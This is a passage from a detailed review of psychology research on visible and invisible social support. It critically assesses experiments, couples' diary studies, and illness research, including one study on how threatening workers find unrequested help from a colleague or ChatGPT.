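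The two theses are hard to reconcile with any simple rule. Support may calm a person while she waits but distract her while she is speaking, though this is a guess, since neither experiment varied the timing. Both theses found that people's hearts can react to help when their reported feelings don't, which is a reason not to rely too much on a single distress scale.

### Unrequested help at work

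More recent experiments directly measure whether help makes recipients feel incompetent. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the worker asked for help, and in others a colleague called Taylor or ChatGPT offered it unprompted. When the worker asked, the helper was also either Taylor or ChatGPT. Participants then rated how much the help threatened their view of themselves, with items such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

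| Average threat rating | Worker asked for help | Help came unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from both the colleague and ChatGPT, but the gap was three times as wide for the colleague. Asking a colleague for help seems to have carried little threat, while asking ChatGPT carried more. Harari and Amir attribute this to people expecting to return a colleague's favour one day, which they cannot do for a machine. They did not measure whether participants were thinking about returning favours, so this is an interpretation.

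The difference between requested and unrequested help makes sense if help does harm by implying that the recipient is incompetent. A worker who asks for help, as Maria does when she asks Tom to play the interviewer, has already admitted that she needs it. Unrequested help shows her that someone else has noticed a need, perhaps before she has.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared two forms of unrequested help from an AI built into presentation software. In one, the system offered to help and waited for an answer. In the other, it produced a draft and attached it. Harari and Amir expected the offer to be less threatening because it left the worker a choice, but she could decline only after hearing what the offer implied. The threat ratings were 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = .518), compared with 2.47 when the worker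 had asked for help.

All of the help in these stories was visible, so the experiments support the idea that visible help can imply the recipient is incompetent, but they don't test whether invisible help avoids the problem. They also record reactions to an imagined message. Harari and Amir point out that workers might respond differently to a real tool they had used for months, and that preparing a presentation puts a person's competence on display more than routine work does. "Hey, let me help you with this" is also a rather brash opening, and a more tactful one might have threatened people less.

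Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Semmer and colleagues gave 468 Swiss employees eight statements about help that goes wrong, such as colleagues who help but add reproaches, help reluctantly, expect endless gratitude, or suggest a solution too soon. Employees who met more of this reported more strain and less favourable attitudes. The association was not strong, but it held after controlling for neuroticism, other job stressors, good support, and how the employees had been doing in an earlier wave of the survey. The statements all describe help given in a slighting way. A colleague could correct nearly all of these faults by being more considerate, without hiding anything.

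### When the outcome is performance

The design of the speech experiments limits what they can show. All the participants were women students, and the helper was a stranger whom they met for a few minutes and would not meet again. A stranger's unsolicited advice may seem more critical than the same words from a husband who has shown his respect for years, but a husband's doubts may hurt more because he knows his wife better. The meeting was also too short for recipients to find out what the helper was doing, or to feel indebted.

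None of the women gave the speech. Bolger and Amarel measured distress beforehand, so they could not tell whether the advice would have helped anyone speak better. Their finding that the advice had no effect of its own therefore concerns only distress. Advice about a speech is meant to improve the speech, and a person can be just as nervous as before and still do better.

Moll and colleagues used a different task, golf putting. They recruited 105 undergraduates, 62 women and 43 men, with little or no experience of golf. Each putted ten balls from three metres at a circular target about 11 centimetres across. To create some pressure, the researchers promised prize money to the five best players and displayed a leader board of invented scores. They measured performance by the average distance between the ball and the target.

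The helper was again an actor, this time a young man who appeared to have just finished the task. He gave either advice or encouragement, visibly or invisibly. For visible advice, he asked if he could say something to the participant and told them to "relax, take your time, and focus on the target". For invisible advice, he told the experimenter that everyone who did those things could do well. For visible encouragement, he assured the participant that they had nothing to worry about and would do well. For invisible encouragement, he said the same about everyone. A fifth group heard no support, and each group had 21 people.

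| Support | Average distance from the target | Average confidence beforehand (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible advice | 56.2 cm | 40.1 |
| Invisible advice | 49.3 cm | 46.1 |
| Visible encouragement | 49.6 cm | 53.6 |
| Invisible encouragement | 71.7 cm | 52.9 |
| None | 67.2 cm | 44.7 |

Invisible advice and visible encouragement worked equally well, and both groups finished about 18 centimetres closer to the target than the group with no support. Invisible encouragement did not help. People who received it finished 22 centimetres further from the target than people who were given the same encouragement openly, which was the clearest effect of visibility in the experiment (p = .001). This is probably because encouragement helps mainly through its message about the recipient, and "everyone will do fine" is not about the recipient in particular.

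The case for invisible advice is weaker than Moll and colleagues suggest. They recommend that athletes pass on tips indirectly, for example by asking the coach a question whose answer a struggling team-mate needs to hear. Invisible advice beat no support, but it was only 7 centimetres better than visible advice, a difference that was far from significant (p = .70). Visible advice was 11 centimetres better than no support, which was also not significant. Invisible advice may well have been better than visible advice, but the data are almost as consistent with no difference.

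The players' confidence also did not explain how well they putted. The two encouraged groups felt equally confident, but one putted about as well as any group and the other was the worst of the five. Players who received visible advice were the least confident, as one would expect if visible advice implies incompetence, but they still putted no worse than those who got no help, and the differences in confidence were not significant (p = .07). Novices may also have had little idea how confident to be.

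A manipulation check suggests why the visible advice did no harm. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the other student had given them advice and whether he had encouraged them. Of the 21 people who got visible advice, 18 said he had encouraged them. They seem to have taken the advice as a friendly tip from someone who had just been through the same thing. They were also beginners at golf, and a beginner loses no standing when told to focus on the target, while a student about to be graded on a speech has more to lose.

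This time, advice had an effect of its own. In both invisible scripts, the actor began by remarking that the task was okay and spoke of everyone, yet players who heard advice finished 22 centimetres closer to the target than those who heard encouragement. Moll and colleagues had reason to expect the tip about focusing on the target to work, because they had taken it from research on what improves putting. The actor also never admitted to needing help, so the comfort of hearing a peer struggle, which was important in Study 3, cannot explain the result.

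The groups were small. Moll and colleagues chose the sample size to detect large effects, and they acknowledge that small samples are more likely to produce false positives. A stranger's encouragement also had an unusual advantage in this experiment, because he had never seen the participant putt and had never tried and failed to reassure them.

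## Indirect help in couples' conversations

In the speech experiments, a stranger with a script gave the help. Partners improvise, and they know each other well enough to see through some of each other's tactics. When a partner's unnoticed help does good, the benefit may come from the provider's skill, since skilled help often passes for ordinary conversation, or from the recipient's unawareness, which spares them the harm of noticing.

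In 2010, psychologists at the University of Minnesota filmed couples talking to find out whether help must be skillful, unnoticed, or both to benefit the recipient. If skill is enough, subtle help should benefit recipients whether or not they notice it. If going unnoticed is enough, even ordinary help should benefit recipients who don't notice it. If both are necessary, subtle help should benefit only recipients who don't notice it.

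### What the observers looked for

The Minnesota researchers recruited 85 couples who had been dating exclusively for at least a year. One partner in each couple, chosen at random, had to name something they wanted to change about themselves that was not a problem in the relationship. Topics included managing time better, being less cynical and exercising more. The other partner was not told to help. The couple then talked alone for seven minutes on camera.

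Recipients rated their anger, anxiety and self-efficacy (how competent and capable they felt) on seven-point scales just before and just after the talk. Afterwards they rated how much emotional and practical support they had received.

Eight trained observers watched all the videos and scored each provider from 1 to 7 on visible and invisible emotional support and on visible and invisible practical support. Providers scored high on invisible support when they played down who was helping whom, so that the two partners sounded like equals having a chat. Using themselves or a third person as an example also counted, as did drawing attention away from the recipient's limits and distress. Visible support made it clear who was helping whom and focused on the recipient's limits and distress.

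Suppose the recipient wants to manage their time better. "You need to write lists, because you always leave things late" is visible support. "My sister writes tomorrow's list before she goes home, and she swears by it" contains the same tip but is about the sister.

These criteria describe what the provider does. Observers cannot see whether the recipient notices the help, so "subtle help" is a better name for what they scored. The criteria also combine indirect wording with not implying that the recipient is incompetent, which the speech experiments had separated, so a high subtlety score cannot show which of the two caused a benefit.

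### Subtle help that recipients barely registered

Subtle help had no significant effect on its own. Its effect depended on how much help the recipient reported, a pattern that statisticians call an interaction. In simplified form, the analysis was:

outcome after = a + m·(outcome before) + s·S + r·R + i·(S × R) + error

S is the observers' rating of subtle help, and R is the recipient's report of how much help they received. One more point of subtle help changes the outcome by s + i·R, so i is how much that effect changes with each extra point of help the recipient reports.

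| Outcome | i for practical support | i for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.35 | +0.22 |
| Anxiety | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.30 | Not significant |

Subtle help did less to reduce anger and anxiety, and less to raise self-efficacy, when recipients reported more help. This pattern gives positive signs for anger and anxiety and a negative sign for self-efficacy.

The effect's size is easiest to see for practical support and anger. Recipients' reports of practical support had a standard deviation of 1.44 points. If subtle help made no difference to recipients who reported an average amount of practical support, then each extra point of subtle help lowered anger by about half a point (0.35 × 1.44) for recipients one standard deviation below average and raised it by the same amount for those one standard deviation above. This estimate is rough because the true effect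 at the average may not be exactly zero.

The Minnesota researchers concluded that invisible support requires both a skilled provider and a relatively unaware recipient. This goes beyond the 2000 proposal, which did not depend on a statistical interaction between the support given and the recipient's awareness of it. The diary data behind that proposal had shown no such interaction.

Some further checks favour the Minnesota conclusion. The pattern was similar when the researchers used providers' own reports of the help they gave instead of the observers' scores. No such interaction was significant for visible support. Controlling for how responsive recipients thought their partners were did not change the results. But the effect of emotional support on anxiety appeared only in men, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggested that comfort men don't notice protects their sense of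 independence. This finding comes from only about 40 of the men in the 85 couples.

"Unaware" also overstates how little these recipients noticed. Recipients rated the practical support they received at 5.47 out of 7 on average. Even someone one standard deviation below average gave a rating of about 4, the middle of the scale, and so thought they had received a moderate amount of help. Recipients also reported more practical support when observers saw more subtle practical help, with a correlation of .35, so on the whole they were noticing help that was supposed to go unnoticed.

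Another weakness is that recipients rated the help and their mood in the same sitting, after the conversation. Someone in a good mood after a conversation full of stories may remember it as just a chat, while someone who is upset may remember the same stories as advice. The first person would then seem to have benefited from subtle help without noticing it, although the good mood came before they rated the help as low.

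The observers' scores are also less trustworthy than they seem. The eight observers' averaged scores for subtle help had a reliability of 0.75 for practical support and 0.77 for emotional support, which implies that the scores of any two observers correlated at only about 0.3. The observers also had trouble telling the two kinds of help apart, and their scores for subtle practical and subtle emotional help correlated at 0.79.

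Observers and couples can disagree about whether any support took place. In *Using Wearables to Study Biopsychosocial Dynamics in Couples*, a study of couples coping with a chronic illness, raters heard support in 6% of audio recordings from daily life, while partners noted it in 53% of their self-reports. Raters may miss much of what matters to a couple, or couples may define support broadly.

### Goals followed for a year

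A mood rating taken minutes after a conversation is weak evidence of whether the help did any lasting good. To look for longer-term effects, Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013), in *When Visibility Matters*, followed couples in New Zealand for a year. Sixty-one couples were filmed in two five-minute conversations, one about each partner's most important self-improvement goal. Three coders, trained partly on example videos from the Minnesota study, rated visible and invisible emotional support. Invisible support included joking about something else, telling a story about how another person had coped, or straightening the recipient's hair. The coders did not rate practical support.

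After each conversation, recipients rated how distressed they had been during it, how supported they felt, and how successfully it had moved them towards their goal. Every three months for the next year, the researchers telephoned the recipients to ask how much they had changed and how effective their efforts had been. Six couples separated before the first call, leaving 55 for the analysis of goals.

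The table gives the main coefficients. All the outcomes are on seven-point scales, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Felt supported | Thought the talk successful | Achieved the goal over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of visible support | +0.22* | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Change in that effect for each extra point of distress | +0.13* | +0.22* | +0.08 |
| Each extra point of invisible support | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.36* |
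| Change in that effect for each extra point of distress | +0.13 | +0.16 | 0.00 |

The effect of visible support depended on how distressed the recipient was. Each extra point of visible support raised the rating of the talk's success by 0.32 among recipients one standard deviation above the average for distress, and lowered it by 0.28 among those one standard deviation below. Girme and colleagues suggest that open reassurance gives upset people what they need, whereas calm people may take it as a sign that their partner doubts them. However, the distress was mild, at about 3.8 out of 7 for the distressed recipients and about 1.2 for the calm ones, so the study is weak evidence about people in serious trouble.

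Other evidence suggests that people who plainly need comfort do better when they can recognise it. The National Communication Association's *Providing Emotional Support That Facilitates Stress Recovery* (2015) describes a study in which 103 people did stressful tasks, received made-up negative feedback, and then talked to their dating partner for eight minutes. The researchers measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Support sped recovery when recipients clearly identified it, but not when observers saw it and recipients did not report it. The researchers thought that indirect comfort may look like a lack of caring when someone's need is obvious.

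Girme and colleagues concluded that recipients did not notice invisible support, because it did not significantly predict how supported they felt. But the estimate was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.13, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, which easily includes the estimate of 0.22 for visible support. Providers who gave more invisible support reported being more supportive, by 0.23 for each point, but this is not much more than the 0.17 for recipients. A larger sample might have shown that recipients noticed quite a lot.

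The result for goals is stronger. Each additional point in coders' ratings of invisible support, about one standard deviation, went with 0.36 points more achievement over the year, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The link held when the researchers controlled for relationship quality, how supported recipients had felt after the talk, and how often the couple returned to the subject. Feeling supported independently predicted achievement, by 0.19 points for each point. People may therefore benefit both from help they barely notice and from feeling helped.

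It is less clear that invisible support did better than visible support. The two estimates differ by 0.32. If they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.16, making it borderline statistically significant. Partners also gave little invisible support, averaging 2.0 on the seven-point scale against 3.5 for visible support, so the estimate for invisible support mostly compares people who received a little subtle comfort with people who received almost none.

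Girme and colleagues offer two explanations for the long-term benefit. Recipients who don't notice the help may credit themselves with their progress and so keep trying. A story about how someone else coped may also teach recipients a way of coping that they can use later, when the partner isn't there. The study did not test either explanation.

Some goals may also have been easier than others. When Maria says she wants to run more often, Tom may joke and tell stories about his own attempts if he is sure that she will, but offer earnest reassurance if he expects her to fail. If his predictions are right, Maria would do better after subtle help even if the help did nothing. Controlling for her distress during the talk would remove only part of this problem.

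The two studies of filmed conversations also point to different answers on whether subtle help works because it is skillful or because recipients don't notice it. In Minnesota, subtle help worked only when recipients reported little help. In New Zealand, it predicted achievement by itself, and the researchers did not test whether it predicted more among recipients who had felt less supported. The New Zealand result fits the skill explanation at least as well as the unawareness one. The results may differ because mood after seven minutes and progress over a year depend on different things, but each finding rests on one small study.

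Several years later, nobody had replicated the finding about goals. Vowels and Carnelley (2022), in *Partner Support and Goal Outcomes*, combined 36 samples with 10,130 participants and found an average correlation of .25 between a partner's support and progress, commitment or confidence in pursuing a goal. They left out invisible support, judging that there was too little evidence to draw any conclusions because only Girme and colleagues had studied it in relation to goals.

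### Partners who read each other well

A provider who wants to help subtly has to work out what the other person needs without asking many questions, because questions make it obvious who is helping whom. Psychologists call how correctly one person infers another's thoughts or feelings empathic accuracy. Later analyses of the larger bar-examination study and of the Minnesota conversations both link empathic accuracy to invisible support.

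In the bar-examination study, partners guessed the examinee's overall mood each evening on a five-point scale. On days when a partner's guess was further than usual from the examinee's own ratings, the partner was less likely to give invisible practical support, meaning practical help that the examinee did not report. Each extra point of error was associated with about 15% lower odds of such support (95% confidence interval 4% to 25%). Even when the guess was exactly right, the probability of invisible practical support was only about 12%. Accuracy did not predict invisible emotional support or visible support of either kind.

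The Minnesota couples took a more direct test. After the conversation, the recipient watched the video and noted each moment when they remembered having a particular thought or feeling. The provider then guessed what it had been, and eight raters scored the guesses. Providers who guessed better gave more subtle practical help, even after the analysis adjusted for how much visible help they gave. Better guessing was also linked to subtle emotional help, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment.

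Practical support may require more knowledge of the person than encouragement does. A tip about writing lists helps only someone who is disorganised, while a reminder of what someone does well is useful on many occasions.

The findings on empathic accuracy concern who gives invisible support and do not show that it works. The bar-examination diaries come from the study that failed to find a benefit from invisible support. Recipients whose partners read them accurately were in better moods in both samples, but 85 couples were too few to test whether subtle help was the reason. A perceptive partner probably does many other things well, such as knowing when to drop a subject. Some of the benefit the Minnesota researchers attributed to subtle help may therefore come from living with a perceptive person.

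### Experiments that assigned the help

In the filmed conversations, as in the diaries, providers decided for themselves how to help. Two later experiments assigned the help instead.

*Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment with 255 pairs of people. The researchers varied how person-centred the provider's messages were, meaning how far they acknowledged the recipient's feelings and helped the recipient explore them. The quality of the messages still made a difference three weeks later, both when recipients had thought well of the messages and when they had found them unsupportive but the provider or an observer had rated them as supportive.

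Compared with the filmed conversations, this is better evidence that good help can work without the recipient's appreciation. It is weaker evidence about whether recipients noticed the help, because someone who gives a low rating may have seen the attempt and thought little of it. The results also differed depending on whether the provider was a man or a woman.

Rutherford (2013), who had worked on the Minnesota study, tried to randomly assign unawareness as well, to test whether subtlety and unawareness cause the benefit. In her experiment, reported in *Attention and support visibility in the receipt of social support*, 114 people did a mildly stressful task and received a note that they believed came from their romantic partner. The note contained invisible support, visible support or no support, at random. Some people, also chosen at random, read it under cognitive load, meaning an extra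 mental demand took up part of their attention.

If subtlety and unawareness both matter, distracted people who got the subtle note should have reported the least support and benefited the most. Rutherford found little evidence for this or her other predictions, though some results were consistent with the theory of invisible support.

The experiment was not decisive. Three kinds of note, each read with or without distraction, make six conditions. If the groups were equal, each had about 19 people, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Distraction may also have kept people from taking in the useful part of the note, and a note from one's partner in the middle of a task is hard to mistake for small talk. Even so, her result leaves the claim that subtlety and unawareness must go together dependent on the study of 85 Minnesota couples, which did not assign help or awareness.

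## When noticed help does as well or better

Unnoticed help can compare well with noticed help without doing the recipient any good. If noticed help leaves people more distressed and unnoticed help leaves them as they were, hiding the help avoids that harm, but the recipients would be just as well off if nobody had helped. To show that unnoticed help benefits people, researchers have to compare it with no help for the same trouble. Couples' diaries rarely allow this comparison, because on most days without help there was no trouble to help with.

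### Days with and without a problem

In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable asked 67 couples (average age 25) to fill in a short questionnaire every night for two weeks. Each partner reported whether they had told the other about something bad that happened outside the relationship, such as at work, and whether the other had brought a concern to them. Maisel and Gable matched the two partners' answers and sorted the days into four kinds. The table gives their estimates of how the recipient felt, adjusted for the day before.

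| Kind of day | Days | Sadness | Anxiety | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reported that the recipient had shared a problem | 538 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| Only the partner reported helping | 318 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 3.23 |
| Only the recipient reported help | 337 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 3.16 |
| Both reported help | 683 | 1.36 | 1.73 | 3.15 |

All scales run from 1 to 5. The adjustment shifts every figure (average sadness over the whole study was 1.44), so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

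Maisel and Gable presented this as a replication of the first bar-examination study, from 2000, and in one respect it is. Compared with days when nobody shared a problem, sadness was 0.30 higher when both partners reported help and only 0.06 higher when the recipient missed it, an increase that fell just short of the usual standard for significance. But in the 2000 study, examinees did best after days of unnoticed help, better than after days with no help. Here, recipients felt best when there was no problem to report, and unnoticed help at most brought them back close to that level.

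The size of the problem may account for much of the difference between noticed and unnoticed help in Maisel and Gable's data, though bringing someone with a problem nearly back to the mood of a day without one would still be a real achievement. They counted a day as one of unnoticed help when the partner reported responding to a concern and the recipient reported not having raised one. A problem that the recipient doesn't remember raising was probably smaller than one that both partners remember at bedtime, and sadness in the table rises in the same order.

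Maisel and Gable checked whether low mood was driving their results. The previous day's mood predicted neither whether people shared a problem nor how well their partner responded. A lingering bad mood is therefore an unlikely cause, but a bad afternoon could still be one, because it comes after the previous day's questionnaire and before that evening's conversation.

The comparison days have a weakness too, since some people must have had a bad day and kept it to themselves. Maisel and Gable think this was uncommon, because people were calmer on those days than on days when they shared a problem and got a good response. This weakness is worse in diaries that only ask whether the person received support. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* points out that a "no" may mean an uneventful day or a day when the partner was unkind.

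### Responsive help

Maisel and Gable were mainly interested in how good the help was. Recipients who had shared a problem rated how far their partner had understood them, made them feel valued for their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. Partners rated how far they had tried to do these things. Maisel and Gable called a day responsive if its rating was at or above the average, and unresponsive if it was below.

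The next table shows how each kind of day differed from days when nobody shared a problem. "Noticed" here covers only days when the recipient alone reported help. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Noticed, unresponsive | Noticed, responsive | Unnoticed, unresponsive | Unnoticed, responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.28* | +0.02 | +0.14* | −0.01 |
| Anxiety | +0.32* | +0.15* | +0.13 | −0.01 |
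| Connectedness | −0.48* | +0.17* | −0.23* | +0.06 |
| Security in the relationship | −0.21* | +0.09* | −0.14 | 0.00 |

Responsiveness made far more difference than visibility. When recipients noticed the help, connectedness was 0.65 points higher if the help was responsive than if it wasn't. On days when the help was responsive, connectedness differed by only 0.11 points between noticed and unnoticed help, a gap that chance could easily produce in a study of this size.

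Responsive help that people noticed left them feeling closer to their partner than on a day when nothing had gone wrong. They were still a little more anxious, as you would expect after a problem. Responsive help that people didn't notice left all four measures unchanged. So the study gives no evidence that unnoticed help is better than responsive noticed help for sadness, and its limited evidence on closeness favours noticed help.

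The second of the three statements, about abilities and opinions, is nearly the opposite of the message of incompetence, so a partner who scores high on it has helped without suggesting that the recipient can't cope. Open advice also did no harm in Bolger and Amarel's third speech experiment once the actor had removed that suggestion.

In the table, the recipient rated the help on noticed days and the partner rated it on unnoticed days. A sad person may well find a partner less understanding than a cheerful person would, so the 0.28 for sadness on noticed days is probably too high. Recipients' moods can't have affected their partners' ratings as directly, so the result for unnoticed days is in some ways more persuasive.

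This finding is also odd, because it is hard to see how poor help could have made recipients sadder if they didn't notice it. Perhaps a partner who admits making little effort to understand had been tired or irritable all evening, and the recipient noticed the irritability. The rating would then reflect the whole evening rather than one conversation.

Semmer and colleagues observe that some support fails because it lacks something that support needs, even though nothing in it is insulting. Hiding help can conceal a slight, but it can't supply something missing, such as understanding.

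### The day after

Invisible support might also take longer to have an effect. In *Does support need to be seen?* (2018), Girme and colleagues used three diary studies, with 322 married couples in all, to compare how recipients felt on the day of the help and on the next day. On days of visible support, recipients were more satisfied with their relationship but also more anxious. Invisible support had no significant effect on the same day, but recipients were more satisfied with their relationship the next day.

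The third study suggests a possible reason. On the day after invisible support, recipients were also happier with their partner's helpful behaviour, such as doing household chores, and with the time they spent together. They may have noticed the help late. For example, Maria might go to bed without thinking about the washing-up and find a clean kitchen in the morning. She now knows that her partner helped, although she wrote in her diary the night before that nobody had. If so, the benefit depends on the recipient finding out, and help that stayed hidden for good might not bring it.

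As with the bar-examination diaries, a pleasant evening together would also fit the data, and the diaries cannot separate the two explanations.

The case for hiding help is weaker than the absence of anxiety suggests. Invisible support spared recipients the anxiety and improved their view of the marriage a day later, but visible support brought a similar improvement on the day itself.

### Who gains from noticed help

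Some recipients seem to do better than others when they know about the help. The diary study by Gleason, Iida and colleagues (2008) linked received help to both closeness and worse mood, but people who gained more closeness tended to have a smaller drop in mood. People who give some help back also seem to do better, as the larger bar-examination study suggested.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Role of Emotional Support Equity in Marital Relationships*, tested whether the same is true later in life. They interviewed 672 married Americans aged 43 to 86 by telephone on eight consecutive days. On days when people received emotional support from their spouse, their negative mood was 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Giving support back on the same day made no significant difference overall (−0.011, p = .670).

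That average combined results that differed greatly by age. Above about 64, people who received support felt better if they had also given some that day. Between 47 and 64, also giving support made no reliable difference, and below 47, people who did both felt worse than people who only received. Chen and colleagues had expected giving to help at every age. They suggest that people in their forties, who may be looking after both children and parents, experience returning support as one more demand.

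The result for people under 47 is fragile, because the youngest person in the sample was 43 and the average age was 62. Days when partners comfort each other are also often days when something has gone wrong for both of them. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the day's stressors, but measured them with only a short set of questions. If the pattern for older people holds up, they would lose more than middle-aged people when comfort is hidden from them, because they seem to gain the most from returning it.

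Another condition is whether the help meets two needs, truth and control. Truth is understanding one's situation, and control is feeling able to manage it. In *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support*, Zee, Bolger and Higgins (2020) proposed that support benefits people when it meets both needs. They tested this in a long series of studies, which included coded conversations and a speech task with measures of cardiovascular response. In most of the studies they also measured responsiveness, to see whether it predicts different things than meeting these needs does.

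Unnoticed advice can meet both needs. Someone who picks up a tip from a friend's story understands the task better and still feels that the work is their own. Unnoticed practical help meets them less well. A wife whose husband quietly pays the electricity bill is spared a chore, but she knows less about the household's affairs than she thinks and gets no practice running them. Telling her would meet the first need, but whether it helped with the second would depend on how he told her.

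People also differ in what they want from help. In 2018, Zee, Bolger, Higgins and two others found that direct help did more good for people high in "locomotion", psychologists' term for the drive to start on a goal and keep going. Such a person may take "write the ending first" as a way to get on with the job, while someone else would take it as criticism.

Other people seem to do better when help is less conspicuous. A 2019 paper in the University of Auckland's list of relationship research reports that invisible support helps highly avoidant people, who dislike depending on others, to feel autonomous. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals*, a three-week diary study, found that people whose self-worth depended heavily on others' love and approval felt worse after a partner gave them emotional support. The study didn't test whether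 hiding the support would have prevented this.

Whether the recipient needs the help also matters. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* describes earlier research in which received help was more strongly linked to mental health once researchers considered whether the recipient felt a need for it. This fits the finding that open comfort did most for recipients who were already upset. Help that isn't needed can be irritating even when it is accurate, as when a colleague explains something you already know.

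Need, age, motivation, attachment and the wish to reciprocate may each affect whether noticed help does as well as unnoticed help or better, but the evidence for each comes from only one or two studies, mostly correlational. With so many candidates, some will appear to matter by chance. *Visible and Invisible Social Support* asks when people need invisible rather than visible support, which is a better question than which kind is better in general. The evidence does not yet give helpers a rule to follow.

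### Long illness and treatment

Most of the research that favours unnoticed help concerns a stress that ends on a known date, such as an exam or a speech, whereas help with a chronic illness goes on for years. Lichtman, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Can't you see I'm trying to help?*, chose to study noticed and unnoticed help with type 1 diabetes because the illness gives partners so many occasions to step in. They assume that neither kind of help is beneficial in itself, and that the value of each depends on circumstances such as how satisfied the couple are with their relationship.

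In *Invisible versus Visible Social Support and Social Control*, Tatar collected daily diaries from 129 older couples in which one spouse had type 2 diabetes. She studied both support and social control, meaning efforts to improve someone's health behaviour, such as cooking without sugar or keeping biscuits out of the house. Neither unnoticed support nor unnoticed control was linked to the patients' negative mood, but unnoticed control was linked to lower self-efficacy.

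This is awkward for the theory, because protecting people's sense of competence is one of the main reasons for hiding help. Patients who are managing badly may attract more control, in which case their low confidence came first. Or patients may half notice the control. Someone who finds the biscuits gone may infer a more hurtful judgment of their willpower than their spouse would have expressed.

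Tatar's result also complicates the favourable finding on unnoticed influence and blood sugar, though the two are compatible, since a patient can have better readings and less confidence. If both are right, a spouse's hidden control would do more for the patient's glucose this week than for their ability to manage alone next year. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, and Tatar concluded only that the benefits of unnoticed help may not extend to chronic illness.

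Infertility treatment is also long and uncertain. The Polish couples in *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment* had been trying to conceive for about four years on average. They filled in one questionnaire, rating the support they gave and received. The researchers scored invisible support as the gap between the two partners' ratings, and expected it to help both partners.

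Invisible support had no overall link with depression or with a sense of purpose in life, but among wives it was linked to more depression. For each point by which a husband's rating of his help exceeded his wife's, her depression score was 0.62 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The couples' ratings usually differed by half a point or less, so the typical difference in depression was about 0.3 points.

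This apparent evidence that unnoticed help does harm may only restate the study's finding that wives who reported more support were less depressed. Given that finding, any score that subtracts the support a wife reports will tend to rise with her depression, even if her husband's unnoticed efforts had no effect. Depressed people may also overlook or forget help. Only 31 of the 95 couples who agreed to take part returned the questionnaires, so the study can at most raise doubts about whether concealment suits people in this situation.

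Noticed help does not always show a benefit in illness either. *Social support, social constraint, and psychological adjustment in patients with colorectal cancer* (2025) found no significant link between the support patients reported receiving and either their depressive symptoms or their satisfaction with life. Its findings suggest that bad exchanges matter more, particularly social constraint, the feeling of being unable to talk openly with other people. In the Minnesota study, observers gave partners credit for subtle comfort when they drew attention away from the recipient's distress. A healthy person worried about time management may be glad of the distraction, but a cancer patient who wants to talk could take it as a sign that their partner doesn't want to discuss the illness.

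More recent work on couples living with HIV points the other way from the cancer study. *Social support exchange and relationship satisfaction among couples living with HIV* (2026) found that people who reported receiving more emotional support were more satisfied with their relationship, whether or not they had the virus themselves. Satisfied people may be more likely to see their partner as supportive, though. The paper recommends that counsellors encourage couples to thank each other for support, which they can do only when they notice it.

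### What unnoticed help gives up

The clearest loss when help goes unnoticed is gratitude. Psychologists who study gratitude define it as the emotion people feel when they realise that something good has happened because of someone else's thoughtfulness, so people can't feel grateful for help they don't notice. A leading theory holds that gratitude helps people find good partners, reminds them of a partner's value, and binds the two together. If so, a helper who conceals the help gives up all three effects.

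In *Building happier bonds*, Roth, Good and colleagues (2024) surveyed 163 Swiss couples, together for 31 years on average, to examine how much gratitude might matter. Each person rated how much support they gave their partner under stress, how grateful the partner was for it, and their own satisfaction with the relationship.

People who gave more support were more satisfied. The gratitude they saw in their partner accounted for about 72% of that association among women and about 29% among men. Supporters who saw more gratitude also had more satisfied partners. After accounting for gratitude, there was almost no direct link between one person's support and the other's satisfaction.

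The data don't justify taking this literally, which would mean that support helps a relationship mainly when the recipient is grateful for it and that unnoticed support does little. Roth and colleagues questioned the couples only once, so being satisfied may lead people to see more gratitude and remember giving more support. They also measured gratitude as the helper saw it, not as the recipient felt it. The links between one partner's support and the other's satisfaction were small, and Roth and colleagues advise caution about them. They didn't measure unnoticed help at all, so any loss from hiding it is an inference from what gratitude is and does.

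Their discussion adds that people under stress often have no strength left to help in return, and that thanking the helper may keep the exchange fair. This might ease the burden of being helped, because recipients can give something back straight away. Help that people don't notice creates no debt, so in that respect it needs no thanks. But the helper knows what they have given, and if this happens month after month, the imbalance is real to them.

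There is some evidence that helpers do better when their help is noticed. *Short- and long-term effects of support visibility* followed 145 people whose spouses had osteoarthritis of the knee and found that helping was less wearing when the patients were aware of it, both from day to day and over the following 18 months. The paper suggests making patients more aware of what their spouses do. In the infertility study, husbands were less depressed the more support their wives reported receiving. The researchers thought that a man may feel better when his wife confirms that he has helped.

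When help goes unnoticed, the recipient may lose some of their general sense that their partner is understanding and caring, which matters more than closeness on any one evening. Maisel and Gable suggest that people build this sense from how the partner responds to particular troubles, and Gable and colleagues argued much the same about responses to good news. If they are right, someone whose partner has helped them for years without their knowledge could still expect to face the next crisis alone.

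## Unlabelled, anonymous and secret help

How much a recipient loses when help goes unnoticed depends on what the helper hides. A friend who works a tip into a story hides only her intention to help. Someone who pushes cash through a neighbour's door hides his name. A husband who quietly pays an overdue bill hides the fact that he did anything, and he may one day have to lie to keep it hidden. A diary study could count the tip, the payment and the lie as invisible support, but they differ in what the recipient could find out by asking and in whether anyone has deceived them.

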